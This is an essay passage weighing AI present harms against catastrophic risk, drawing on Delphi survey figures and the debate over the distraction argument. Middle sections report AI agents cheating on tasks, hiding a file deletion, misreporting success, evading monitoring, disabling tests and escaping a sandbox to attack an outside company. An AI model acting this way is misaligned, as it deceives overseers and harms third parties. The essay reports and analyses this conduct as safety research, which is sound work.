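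Gradual disempowerment is a different pathway, and it looks harder to repair. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) discusses an argument about it from Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Ordinary people have some power today because economies, states and cultures need their labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. If AI replaces people in each of these roles, they become less able to correct the problem as it grows.

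Neither pathway has a reliable probability estimate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their paper a first step and leave estimates of relative likelihood to later research. They argue that present harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe, but not that the contribution would be large.

### Do the same technical faults cause small and large failures?

The best-known early list of such faults is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. They thought that discussions of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative, so they described accidents that might happen with an ordinary cleaning robot:

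- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a harmful side effect).
- It gets its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up (reward hacking).
- It throws away somebody's phone because people cannot check every decision it makes (a failure of oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It cleans a factory in a way that was only safe in the office where it learned (a change of setting).

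A cleaning robot can't do much damage, but a more powerful system could have any of these same faults. The tumours in Russell's cancer-curing example are also a harmful side effect.

Ten years later, companies sell AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and these agents make some of the same mistakes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, the same kind of mistake as breaking the vase, and finished without reporting the deletion.

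Each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. The rates Faisal gives, from December 2026, differ enormously:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
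| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan classes this cheating under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risk areas. The other three are chemical weapons, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. It lists bias and data protection as "general" risks. A deleted file therefore counts as evidence of catastrophic risk but a biased decision does not, although both happen in products people use now. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself.

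Agents behave in similar ways outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used agents to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%, or roughly 170 sessions each. Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without permission, or claimed approval that the reviewing agents had never given. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test, then quietly disabled it.

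A more serious case came from OpenAI in July 2026. According to Faisal, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test. To get a better score, the agents escaped, coordinated with each other and attacked an outsider, all of which often feature in catastrophe scenarios.

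### How much does this reveal about far more capable systems?

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that minor cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. On its research blog, Anthropic similarly uses present failures to make abstract threats concrete. Once researchers have found an agent altering records or hiding a change to a program, they can measure how often this happens and build safeguards.

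Some experimental evidence links small and large misbehaviour. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real programming exercises. The model learned to cheat on them, then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. The researchers prevented most of this spread by telling the model during training that cheating on the exercises was acceptable. The link is therefore real but depends on training details that developers can change.

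Greater ability does not seem to make cheating more common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests. The news site CyberScoop adds that the institute found no relation between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated. The researchers suspect that training methods are the cause. Gray Swan's figures fit that explanation, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. If these faults were bound to grow with capability, the newest models should be doing worse. The margins of error are wide, however, ranging from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

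Harm can grow even when the failure rate stays constant or falls. Suppose an agent cheats on one task in a hundred. If people give it ten times as many tasks, and a typical failure does ten times as much damage because the agent now handles payments instead of file storage, the expected damage rises a hundredfold. Developers would have to cut the rate to one in 10,000 to keep the expected damage at its original level.

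To take power from humanity, an AI system would presumably also need to coordinate with others, conceal what it was doing and keep pursuing an aim of its own after its task was over. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic found that its models had attacked real targets, but always while trying to solve the exercise they had been given. They had not coordinated with other agents or hidden the evidence, and in some cases they tried to stop. The company thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

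The first two have turned up elsewhere. OpenAI's agents coordinated, and the research organisation METR lists 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of which involved both overstepping a task and some deception about it. METR collects only cases where something went wrong, so its list can't be used to estimate how common they are. In nearly all the evidence described here, the agent was trying to finish the job or get a good score. The argument about power-seeking depends on agents having an independent and lasting aim, which is the part that today's incidents support least.

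People sometimes excuse the incidents by saying the model thought it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing a record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. This is worrying behavior in present models, whatever it implies about later ones.

The technical continuity is strong for familiar kinds of accidents and misuse, where a more capable agent does the same thing with more access. It is weaker for loss of control to a system that outwits everybody. Such a system might behave well in every test because it recognises tests, and a low cheating rate would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But developers who learn to train honest agents now may solve a large part of the problem before it becomes dangerous.

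### Is catastrophic risk still "long-term"?

Third, the division could fail because the danger may be close. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) covers a November warning by the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic. A figure that high from one person shows little more than how worried some informed people are. But concern is broader than that. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

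Others think the danger is smaller or further away. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament, published in 2023, that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The experts they surveyed in late 2025 disagreed about AI that pursues its own goals. Some thought it implausible with current designs. One expert expected that by 2030 the most advanced models could complete 40-to-80-hour engineering tasks alone, which would make long and sophisticated cyberattacks possible.

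Even if strong AI does not arrive until 2040, that is only fourteen years away. This is a long time for a politician facing an election in two years, but not for someone planning a power station or a pension scheme. Most people alive today would live to see the kind of systems that writers in 2016 called long-term. Mass unemployment, supposedly a short-term issue, might come after AI that is capable enough for people to lose control of it.

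A disaster might come long after highly capable AI arrives, or not at all, so a forecast of when the AI will arrive is not enough to date the disaster. "Long-term" still describes the effects of extinction or permanent disempowerment, which would reach every later generation. Whether it also describes when the danger begins now depends on which forecaster one believes.

### What do experts expect by 2030?

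One way to avoid the labels is to ask about every risk over the same period. Saeri and colleagues did this with 272 experts from 37 countries, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The study appeared in June 2026, and its many co-authors include Bucknall, Ó hÉigeartaigh and members of the panel.

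The experts considered 24 risks, from unequal performance across groups to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to September 2030. Level 3, "substantial", includes between 1 and 99 deaths. Level 4, "severe", goes up to a million deaths. Level 5, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to rights, privacy or democracy, such as a total surveillance state.

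They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts, which the researchers deliberately left vague. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual came out as follows:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
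|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The severity scores are nearly equal. The chances of catastrophe differ more, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap (16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information).

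Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, environmental harm still had a 12% chance and inequality and unemployment 11%, compared with 9% for misaligned AI, the classic long-term risk. All 24 stayed above 5%, including discrimination, loss of privacy and toxic content. On these figures, some of the most familiar present harms are about as likely as misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

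When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, their top choices also included both kinds. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%.

Much depends on the definition of "catastrophic" here, which sets a low bar compared with extinction. Its two thresholds, a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, are also far from equivalent. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, and by that standard a $100 billion loss is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths.

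Present harms can also reach the money threshold without any dramatic event. One panellist wrote that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination, in areas such as recruitment, insurance and loans, under $20 billion a year. If that is right and the losses are added together, they reach $100 billion in five years. That would be a very serious injustice, but far short of the end of civilisation. The researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion after a trial run because estimates of some existing damage had already passed that figure.

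Another panellist asked what the harm should be compared with. A formula for estimating kidney function works less well for some groups of patients, and overestimating their kidney function can keep them off the list for a transplant, and some of them die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover. It isn't obvious whether all those deaths should count against the formula, or only the extra ones. The survey did not settle this for AI, and different experts may have answered differently.

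The experts may also have been too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each expert was judging the dangers they had chosen to study. Only 34 of them claimed expertise in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths. Adding up the 24 percentages would also be wrong, since one disaster could count under several headings.

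Despite these doubts, the comparison between risks still roughly holds, because the same people rated them all on the same scale over the same five years. They saw a chance of very large harm from almost everything on the list, with no gap between a group of small, certain harms and a group of huge, remote ones.

The panel also broadly agreed that AI users and the affected public are highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI have the main responsibility for addressing them. It rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. These judgments were much the same for present harms as for catastrophic ones.

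### Would the same remedies work?

Two problems can share a cause and still need different solutions. Smoking causes both heart attacks and lung cancer. Persuading people to stop helps with both, but unblocking an artery doesn't remove a tumour.

Some remedies may reduce several AI risks at once. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a developer may reduce all of these risks by training it better, filtering its output or stopping thieves from copying it. Other risks come from the structure of markets. A company could become too powerful because its AI is better than everyone else's, and no filter would prevent that, even if the AI were perfectly obedient. For these risks, Saeri and colleagues look to competition policy, labour protections and public institutions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*,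 which summarises the findings, also notes that model guardrails alone may not solve such problems.

A legislator who sorted risks by remedy would group them differently from the usual division. Scams are a present harm and biological weapons a catastrophic risk, but they would go together because both depend partly on which requests a model refuses. Unemployment and gradual disempowerment would also go together, because both concern what happens when nobody needs human labour.

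Other pairs of risks need separate remedies. Hiring software that treats women unfairly and a model that would help someone grow a virus require different tests and different safeguards. Even when the fault is identical, a remedy that is good enough for one agent with a limited job may fail at a larger scale.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, and found that cheating can spread from one agent to another. Rejecting bad work, the usual remedy, did not work well when agents could see each other's submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, but 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In a related experiment, most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected". The effect also lasted. When agents moved on to a new problem, with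 no teammates' work to look at, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had watched a cheat get accepted and 32% among those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Whoever runs such a group therefore has to hide cheats from the other agents as well as reject them, a problem that does not arise when supervising a single agent.

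Price argues that having the same institutions deal with both kinds of risk would reduce inefficient specialisation. That is reasonable where the remedies overlap, such as training honest agents, investigating incidents and holding developers responsible, but specialists in employment law and in biosecurity would still have mostly different work. The Delphi study can't show how large the overlap is, because Saeri and colleagues asked how bad each risk was and who should deal with it, but not which measures would work.

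## How is concern about one risk supposed to crowd out the other?

Even if present harms and catastrophic risks share some causes and remedies, they may still compete for the same front page or the same research budget. The distraction argument is the claim that concern about catastrophic risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. It has three premises:

1. People have only a limited amount of some resource for dealing with the dangers of AI.
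2. Concern about catastrophic risk takes some of that resource away from present harms.
3. The resource would do more good if it went to present harms.

The conclusion is that people should talk less about catastrophe, or spend less on preventing it.

Critics usually say that concern about one risk draws attention and resources away from the other, without specifying which resources. This could be true of newspaper coverage but not of research grants, so critics need to make the argument separately for each resource.

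| Resource | What is limited | How catastrophic risk would take it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Airtime, column space and people's capacity for worry | Extinction makes better headlines, and other harms look trivial beside it | Fewer people demand action on present harms |
| Money | Budgets for work on the dangers of AI | Funders prefer projects about future systems | Groups that study bias or fraud have less to spend |
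| Talent | Researchers and their working hours | Able people choose the problem that seems largest | Fewer people find and fix present faults |
| Legislative time | The number of laws a parliament can pass in a year | Legislators write rules for systems that don't exist yet | Present harms stay unregulated |

### How much does one take from the other?

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that attention to one field could either hurt or help a neighbouring one. If the two share a fixed pool of attention, whatever one gains the other loses. But attention to one may also convince people that the whole subject matters, and enough of the new interest may spill over to leave the other better off.

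The displacement rate measures crowding out as the share of each extra unit of funding for one kind of risk that comes out of funding for the other. Suppose a pot of 100 has 20 for catastrophic risk and 80 for present harms, and the part for catastrophic risk doubles to 40. If the pot is fixed, funding for present harms falls by 20 to 60, so the rate is 1. If concern about catastrophic risk also brings in new money and the pot grows to 130, funding for present harms rises by 10 to 90, so the rate is −0.5. If the pot grows to 120, funding for present harms stays at 80, so the rate is 0.

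Critics could still object to the pot of 130, because the share for present harms has fallen from 80% to 69%. They could also ask what would have happened without the extra concern about catastrophic risk. Perhaps the pot would have grown to 130 anyway, because chatbots became popular, and the old split would have given present harms 104 and catastrophic risk 26. In that case the extra concern moved 14 units from present harms to catastrophic risk, a displacement rate of 1, even though spending on present harms went up. Totals from before and after therefore can't settle the question without some idea of what spending would have been otherwise.

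### Public attention

The best-known statement of the argument, the 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price criticised, described extinction warnings as "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors also objected that a narrow group of technology executives and technologists dominated discussion of risk and regulation, which is partly a complaint about who gets to speak. A hearing with only the heads of AI companies as witnesses may produce no evidence about people whom a risk score has harmed, whatever the official topic.

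BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes a different mechanism, in which present harms look inconsequential by contrast: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Even if a newspaper doubled its coverage of AI and printed as much about bias as before, its readers might care less about bias after reading about extinction. They might also care more, since people who learn that a technology is dangerous in one way often become readier to believe that it is dangerous in others. Survey experiments can test which happens.

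*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a *Noema* magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest causal account. They wrote it in response to the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, and they accept that most people who raise the alarm are sincere. They argue that because attention is finite and people take cues from each other about where to direct it, a frightening enough danger can become everybody's focus at once. Regulators and academics follow. Since governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can't study every risk, they expect this focus to displace other work, including work on privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers.

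Richards and colleagues also defend the third premise, which many critics take for granted. They argue that a hostile AI would still need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it couldn't do without us until machines ran everything from mining to data centres. They think people could intervene at each big step towards such an economy, so addressing the risk of extinction can wait. They compare this risk to that of an asteroid strike, which has happened before and on which we spend relatively little.

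The asteroid comparison helps them less than it seems to. Astronomers can say that a large impact is unlikely soon because they have searched the sky and calculated orbits, which was itself an investment in a remote danger. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the later checkpoints, because a system much cleverer than people might persuade or trick them into letting it through.

Richards and colleagues add that the crowding out runs in only one direction. They say that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but "the converse is not true". Scarcity alone can't explain this asymmetry. If a parliament has time for only ten laws, a law on biased hiring takes up one of the ten just as a law on runaway AI does. They suggest two explanations. Extinction is so extreme that it distorts people's priorities in a way that bias doesn't, and solving present problems may also prevent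 the improbable ones. The second explanation holds only to the extent that the two kinds of risk share remedies.

### Money and talent

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the argument about money in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates the effects of automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the outsized attention given to artificial general intelligence. They also object to the outsized resources given to effective altruism, which tries to calculate how to do the most good, and to longtermism, a related school of thought that gives great weight to the far future.

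Loi and colleagues agree that work on present and future systems could in theory help each other, but they think this fails because longtermists compare the two using a framework that "is designed to override the other". Suppose a project cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million, and a funder counts ten trillion possible future people. By that calculation, the project saves an expected ten million lives. It therefore ranks a hundred times higher than a programme that would certainly save 100,000 people, and no amount of evidence about present suffering could change the result.

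They also suspect that these calculations favour disasters with short, simple causes. They consider a gradual collapse that begins with human rights violations and weakened democracies about as plausible as one caused by misaligned AI, but longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that empirical research would be needed to show how common this bias is.

This explains how a longtermist donor might neglect present harms. It doesn't apply to donors who want to prevent a catastrophe for the sake of people alive today, and it doesn't show where a longtermist's money would have gone instead.

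The argument about talent is mostly about researchers' time. Richards and colleagues give the example of a rule that would make researchers fill in questionnaires about whether their work increases existential risk. They fear that this would distract researchers from checking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. A few hours of paperwork seems minor compared with losing a gifted student to existential-risk research for forty years, but that would be a loss only if the student would otherwise have worked on present harms.

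### Legislative time

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, apply the argument to regulators. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list harms from AI: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers out of wages. They argue that AI laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also point to the voluntary promises AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which Hanna and Bender consider toothless and which hinted at theoretical dangers instead of emphasising real ones.

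Their examples of present harm are strong, but "imaginary" no longer describes every scenario well, now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment and attacked another company.

A law meant to reduce one AI risk can make another worse, even if legislators have time to address both. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models for anyone to download. Such limits make sense if the fear is an autonomous AI beyond human control, but they may also make AI systems less transparent and protect the largest companies from competition.

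Someone can accept that time is scarce without dismissing existential risk. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (Brookings, 2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks for now, but calls it crucial for policymakers to understand the existential threat as AI becomes more general. This order of work depends on having enough warning to change it later.

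### The argument after Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger's post had more than 37 million views when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduced it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026).

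Marcus defended Coxon against people who were spreading lies about his career. But he argued that a decade of such warnings had made the situation worse, mainly by making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He also thought nobody had convincingly explained how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to kill every human.

In the same week, *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026) warned that people who blindly believed the predictions would miss real risks, such as economic upheaval. The science writer Philip Ball was angrier with the media in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). He wrote that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had, and wrote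 that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%. He wanted urgent legislation on fraud, sexual images of children, copyright and political deepfakes.

Ball is complaining partly about the quality of the coverage. Ten minutes of television about extinction could teach viewers something if the interviewer asked for the reasoning behind a number. He also blames exaggerated optimism, such as the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. If dramatic claims push out sober ones, utopian promises should do so too.

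Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder case in an interview with Mills (2026), published as *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he said, but he feared that if all the panic was about that, people couldn't talk about anything else. He particularly wanted policies that encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

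Mollick and Marcus reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Mollick takes the danger seriously and objects to the displacement, so evidence that little displacement happens would answer most of his complaint. That evidence would not satisfy Marcus, who thinks the warnings are mostly wrong and do damage of their own. The furore is weak evidence against displacement, because it gave Mollick, Marcus and Ball an occasion to write or talk about present harms. But they might have done so anyway, since Mollick, for example, had a new book to discuss.

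### Does extinction talk serve AI companies?

Critics often add that the warnings are good for business. This is a separate claim, because it could be true even if attention and money were unlimited.

The warnings might work as advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, for the view that claims about existential threats may also create a convenient smokescreen, "whether intentionally or not". Loi and colleagues explain that a company might prefer this danger because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if AI kills everyone. A privacy law, by contrast, could cost it money next year. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, adds that the biggest firms can present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape competition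 and privacy rules.

Language can also shift the blame. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, news reports said that the AI had "gone rogue". Ball prefers computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account. She points out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On that account, the phrase "gone rogue" helps to hide the company's mistake. But people who worry about loss of control would also want to know why the safeguards were off, so the two explanations need not compete.

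The motives behind the warnings are easier to defend than their effects. Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives and senior researchers often tone it down for the press. Ball and Marcus both accept that many of the warnings are sincere. But an insider's account of what colleagues believe doesn't show how investors respond to the warnings.

Marcus thinks investors hand over billions more every time somebody predicts the end of the world, but he doesn't compare this with what they would have done otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the earlier boom, which is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They add that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down their dangers, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. According to a complaint they cite, OpenAI was using restrictive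 agreements in 2024 to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which a company that wanted to advertise those risks would be unlikely to do. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he has an interest in the answer too.

People in the industry also disagree. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved our full attention. If extinction talk obviously helped AI companies, it would be odd for their executives to argue against it.

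The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the distraction argument. The *Nature* editors said that the image of an all-powerful machine weakens the case for regulating the industry. If it weakens the case for all regulation, it also harms efforts to prevent a catastrophe. The warnings would then do serious harm to work on both kinds of risk, and neither would gain from the other's loss.

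### When do worries compete?

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* in reply to readers who had defended a similar argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Alexander applied the argument to other subjects and noted that hardly anyone says we should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence instead, or that concern about nuclear war distracts from the civil war in Ethiopia.

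Alexander borrows two terms from economics. Complements are goods people want together, such as printers and ink, while substitutes replace each other, such as tea and coffee. Worries about two kinds of police abuse are complements, because evidence of one makes people readier to believe in the other. Worries about unrelated subjects barely affect each other, even though they compete for space in the same newspapers. He finds it suspicious that near-term and long-term AI risk are almost the only pair of substitutes anybody mentions.

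Alexander's examples are persuasive about conversation, but people do argue this way about budgets. For example, they often say that money should be spent at home instead of on foreign aid. Alexander himself recalls an article arguing that money for research into curing disabilities should go to supporting disabled people now. That argument made sense to him because a single agency or charity might have money earmarked for disability and have to divide it.

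He denied that long-term AI work has a budget of that sort. Donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk funded the work. If the fund stopped supporting AI work, he expected it to support work on nuclear war or pandemics, not algorithmic bias. The displacement rate for those donations would then be close to 0.

*Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018), written for the Future of Life Institute, had reached the same view of funding, describing "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Krakovna also thought that few researchers were changing fields, partly because people who care most about social justice tend to choose different problems from people who care most about the distant future. But she conceded that there was a trade-off in media coverage. Most articles about advanced AI were so alarmist, she wrote, that she would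 be happy if journalists stopped writing about superintelligence altogether. Five years later the same institute published the pause letter, which encouraged more coverage of the subject.

The reply about money is strongest for private donors who already have a cause, and weaker for governments. Loi and colleagues mention the Alignment Project, a British research programme backed by government, industry and philanthropists. A ministry with one budget for AI research faces the choice that Alexander described for disability, and so does a university department with one post to fill. As public money enters the field, the displacement rate could rise even if it was once close to 0.

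Another reply to the critics of 2023, made by Brauner and Chan in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, is that the two kinds of risk share some remedies. Krakovna gives interpretability as an example. A tool that shows why a model rejected a loan application might also help show whether a more capable model is hiding something. In such cases, the same spending addresses both risks.

### The complaint from the other side

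Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet. He concluded that such calls come overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side, and that people in AI safety almost never express annoyance to him about ethicists' actual work. He belongs mainly to the safety side and relied on his own reading and conversations.

There is an opposite complaint, however, and it is usually about labels. Some people who work on catastrophic risk fear that present-harm work under the name of "safety" dilutes their field. The argument has premises of its own:

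1. Donors and governments set money aside for "AI safety" or "alignment" because they fear a catastrophe.
2. The same words also cover work on present systems, such as making a chatbot less offensive.
3. That work is easier to define, measure and finish, so it wins a growing share of the grants.
4. Much of it would not help to control a system far more capable than today's.

Spending on safety can rise while spending on catastrophic risk, the danger that motivated it, falls. Suppose 40 units go to projects labelled "safety", but 25 of them pay for politer chatbots and cleaner training data, leaving 15 for catastrophic risk. Anyone who adds up grants by label will count all 40 as spending on catastrophic risk and conclude that present harms are being crowded out.

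A chatbot that refuses to write slurs also looks safer than one that doesn't. A developer may take this as evidence that it can safely release a stronger model, though the refusals show little about how a later model will behave. A legislature that has just passed a safety law may likewise think it has done enough. People who want to halt the development of superintelligence also worry that companies given a list of specific faults will fix those faults and carry on.

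A new name doesn't solve the problem for long, because any term that attracts money also attracts people who want to use it for something else. One suggestion is to accept a wide range of people as allies but apply strict criteria to what gets funded. Another is to label grants by the danger they address, so donors know what they are funding.

Nobody knows for certain which research will matter, which weakens the complaint. Häggström thinks the alignment problem is critical but says no convincing plan for solving it exists. It is therefore hard to be sure that a project on present systems, such as training agents to be honest, is irrelevant to solving it.

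The two camps make opposite claims about some of the same money. Loi and colleagues say existential-risk research takes so much alignment funding that immediate dangers, such as emotional manipulation by chatbots, can be neglected. Their opponents say work on such immediate dangers is taking up alignment funding. Both complaints assume that money can move between the two kinds of work. Anyone who tells the critics that the two have separate funding therefore has to explain how alignment funding gets diluted, perhaps because donors misunderstand what they are paying for.

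### Is the dispute really about probabilities?

Häggström thinks that whether existential risk is real may matter even more than crowding out. If it isn't real, there is a strong case for moving the money elsewhere, but if it is, silencing the people who work on it would be a terrible mistake.

The probability of catastrophe matters a great deal when the displacement rate is high and much less when it is low. Suppose an extra unit of work on present harms does 10 points of good, and a unit on catastrophic risk does 6 after allowing for how unlikely the catastrophe is. At a displacement rate of 1, adding a unit of work on catastrophic risk gains 6 points and loses 10, which is a net loss. At 0.5 it loses only 5, so it is worthwhile. At −0.5 it gains 6 and brings in another 5. People who agree about the odds of extinction can therefore disagree about funding because they assume different displacement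 rates, and people who disagree about the odds can both support the extra work. Even at a rate of 0, the extra work uses money that might have gone to something other than AI.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides the best evidence on what people disagree about. It studied 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's technology podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. It used language models to break each guest's opinions about AI risk into a conclusion and the premises behind it, including unstated ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

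Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which the arguments differed. They counted only root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides agreed on everything else.

| Source of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
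| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Two of the guests, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that no safeguard can stay free of errors forever and that people might not recover from a single failure. They disagree about how the technology will develop and whether a mistake could be corrected, which are broadly questions of probability.

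This fits Häggström's view, but it doesn't test the distraction argument directly, because the study compares optimists with pessimists. A researcher who studies biased hiring software may be deeply pessimistic about AI and still think worrying about extinction is a waste of time, and she would fit neither side of that comparison. The guests on one technology podcast are also an odd sample of opinion about AI. Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine could be good.

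Some of the critics also say outright that probabilities aren't the issue. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the real objection is to the framing, because the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate and decide who counts as an expert. Better forecasts would not answer that objection or the one from Loi and colleagues, who hold that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, even if everybody agreed on the chance of extinction.

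## Does attention to existential risk reduce attention to present harms?

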